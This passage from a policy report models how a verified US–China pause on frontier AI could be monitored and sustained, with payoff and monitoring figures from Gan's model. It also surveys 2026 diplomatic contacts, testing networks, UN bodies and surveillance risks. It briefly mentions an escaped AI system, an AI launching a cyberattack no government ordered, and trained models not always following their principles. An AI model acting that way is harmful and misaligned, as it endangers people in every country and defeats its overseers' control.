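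The stakes matter as much as the risk. If control of AI were worth 1 instead of 4, pausing would be the best choice whatever the rival did, even at the risks in the first row. Countries could lower the stakes by promising not to use a lead against each other. One option in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the principles that AI systems are trained to follow, but current training doesn't always make them do so.

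### How long a verified pause could last

The common rule discussed earlier, which cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, looks worse once a foreign rival is racing. In Gan's international model, the rival overtakes the leader after about 13.6 months. Slowing down only when the danger is high can be worse still. One such rule raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows at the most dangerous stage and the rival catches up.

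A mutual pause avoids this. In the same model, a 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's programme. If both countries finish their programmes, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower does less safety research than the leader.

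Can two countries in the first row of the table sustain a pause? Each gains 1.5 compared with racing, but could gain another 0.7 by cheating. Gan's agreement holds if monitoring makes cheating unprofitable and costs no more than the countries gain:

m × w ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R))
η × m ≤ C − R

m is the rate at which monitoring catches a cheat, in findings per month, and w is the number of months a country has to respond. T is the payoff to a country that advances alone, R is the payoff when both advance, and C is the payoff when both pause. η is the cost of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27.

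The right side of the first condition is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. If the leader has 12 months to respond, monitoring must produce 0.032 findings a month, which takes 0.86 from each country's gain of 1.5. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then only 32%, but that is enough to deter cheating because a country that gets caught ends up in a damaging race.

Countries in this example can afford to deter cheating, but a government might still cheat, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds. It would then have an alarming 68% chance of getting away with it. Cutting that chance to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

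The follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its initial six-month lag, because it has less left to copy as it closes the gap. Early on, 81% of its progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. Shared safety research could shorten the 12 months if it also revealed capabilities. Better security would lengthen them, and halving the rate at which methods spread adds 2.9 months.

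Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain, and the agreement breaks down even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can hold |
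|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 months |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

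The dates are illustrative, since Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence for either. Gan also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the model's scenario, a follower that cheated and overtook a paused leader would still finish second once the leader resumed, so cheating might be less tempting than the table implies.

Believing that a race is very dangerous can also make an agreement harder to enforce. If Gan replaces the mild risks in the example with the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. The rival can work this out, so monitoring doesn't deter it, as in the third row of the payoff table. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to race to be believable, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries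 only a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement can hold for just 0.1 months.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need a much longer pause, with the United States and China stopping at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restarting in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. On Gan's figures, a five-year pause would also need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips, because growth in the number of chips shortens the time to respond.

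### Contacts between governments in late 2026

No international agreement yet limits the pace of frontier AI, but the United States and China have started to talk. They held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), although officials had also met in Geneva in 2024. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to both the White House and China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026). Xinhua also said that the next round would be in November.

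The channel could help in an emergency, such as an AI system launching a cyberattack that neither government had ordered. But it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common tests and warnings are the easiest goods in the earlier table to supply, because neither country gains much by abandoning them.

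The United States and China have still not made firmer commitments. Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed on human involvement in any major military action. AsiaOne mentions no way to check this promise of mutual restraint, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a person or a machine made a decision inside another country's army. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

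National testing institutes formed a network in November 2024, which has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. Anyone drafting a treaty based on test scores would need to know this. But the network can't require anyone to act on a result, and it doesn't include China.

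The United Nations includes nearly everyone but has even less power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel reports on the evidence without prescribing policy, and the Dialogue is set to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel could help governments form similar beliefs about the risk, which matters a good deal in the game above. But American officials have rejected international governance of AI, and the panel will have limited influence if the country with the leading developers ignores it.

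Even without a treaty, governments could start developing the tools for slowing AI that employees of AI developers requested in July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and decide later whether to use them. These tools would include ways to verify what other countries are doing. The quality of verification technology depends on the best single effort, so one country could pay for chips that report how their owners use them, or for inspection methods that don't reveal trade secrets, and share the designs. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring lengthens the agreement by more than a year. A rival might suspect a back door in equipment the other side designed. Joint development would be slower, but both sides could trust the results more easily.

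### Repression and false information

An agreement to prevent catastrophes would not by itself stop a government from using AI against its own people. An escaped AI system or an engineered virus endangers every country, so each has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. When a government spies on its citizens, they suffer most of the harm, and foreign governments lose little by doing nothing. The government that would have to sign the agreement also gains from the spying.

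Human rights treaties already have this weakness. North Korea is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which promises free expression and fair trials. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights and democracy, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and many would describe surveillance that way.

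Limits on frontier training would also miss most surveillance tools. Facial recognition and software that reads messages need far less computing power than a frontier model, so a country could pass every inspection in Plan A and still watch its whole population. Inspections might even help a ruler, because a government that registers every large cluster of chips can also find out who is using one. An agreement could reduce this danger by keeping customers' data from inspectors as they check how much training takes place, and by requiring domestic courts' approval for any further use of the records.

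False information often crosses borders, but governments produce some of it themselves and are unlikely to give up a tool that works on their rivals. They also disagree about what is false, so a treaty against misinformation could give some of them an excuse for censorship. Countries could more easily agree on a technical standard for signing genuine photographs and documents, since each gains when others can verify its signatures.
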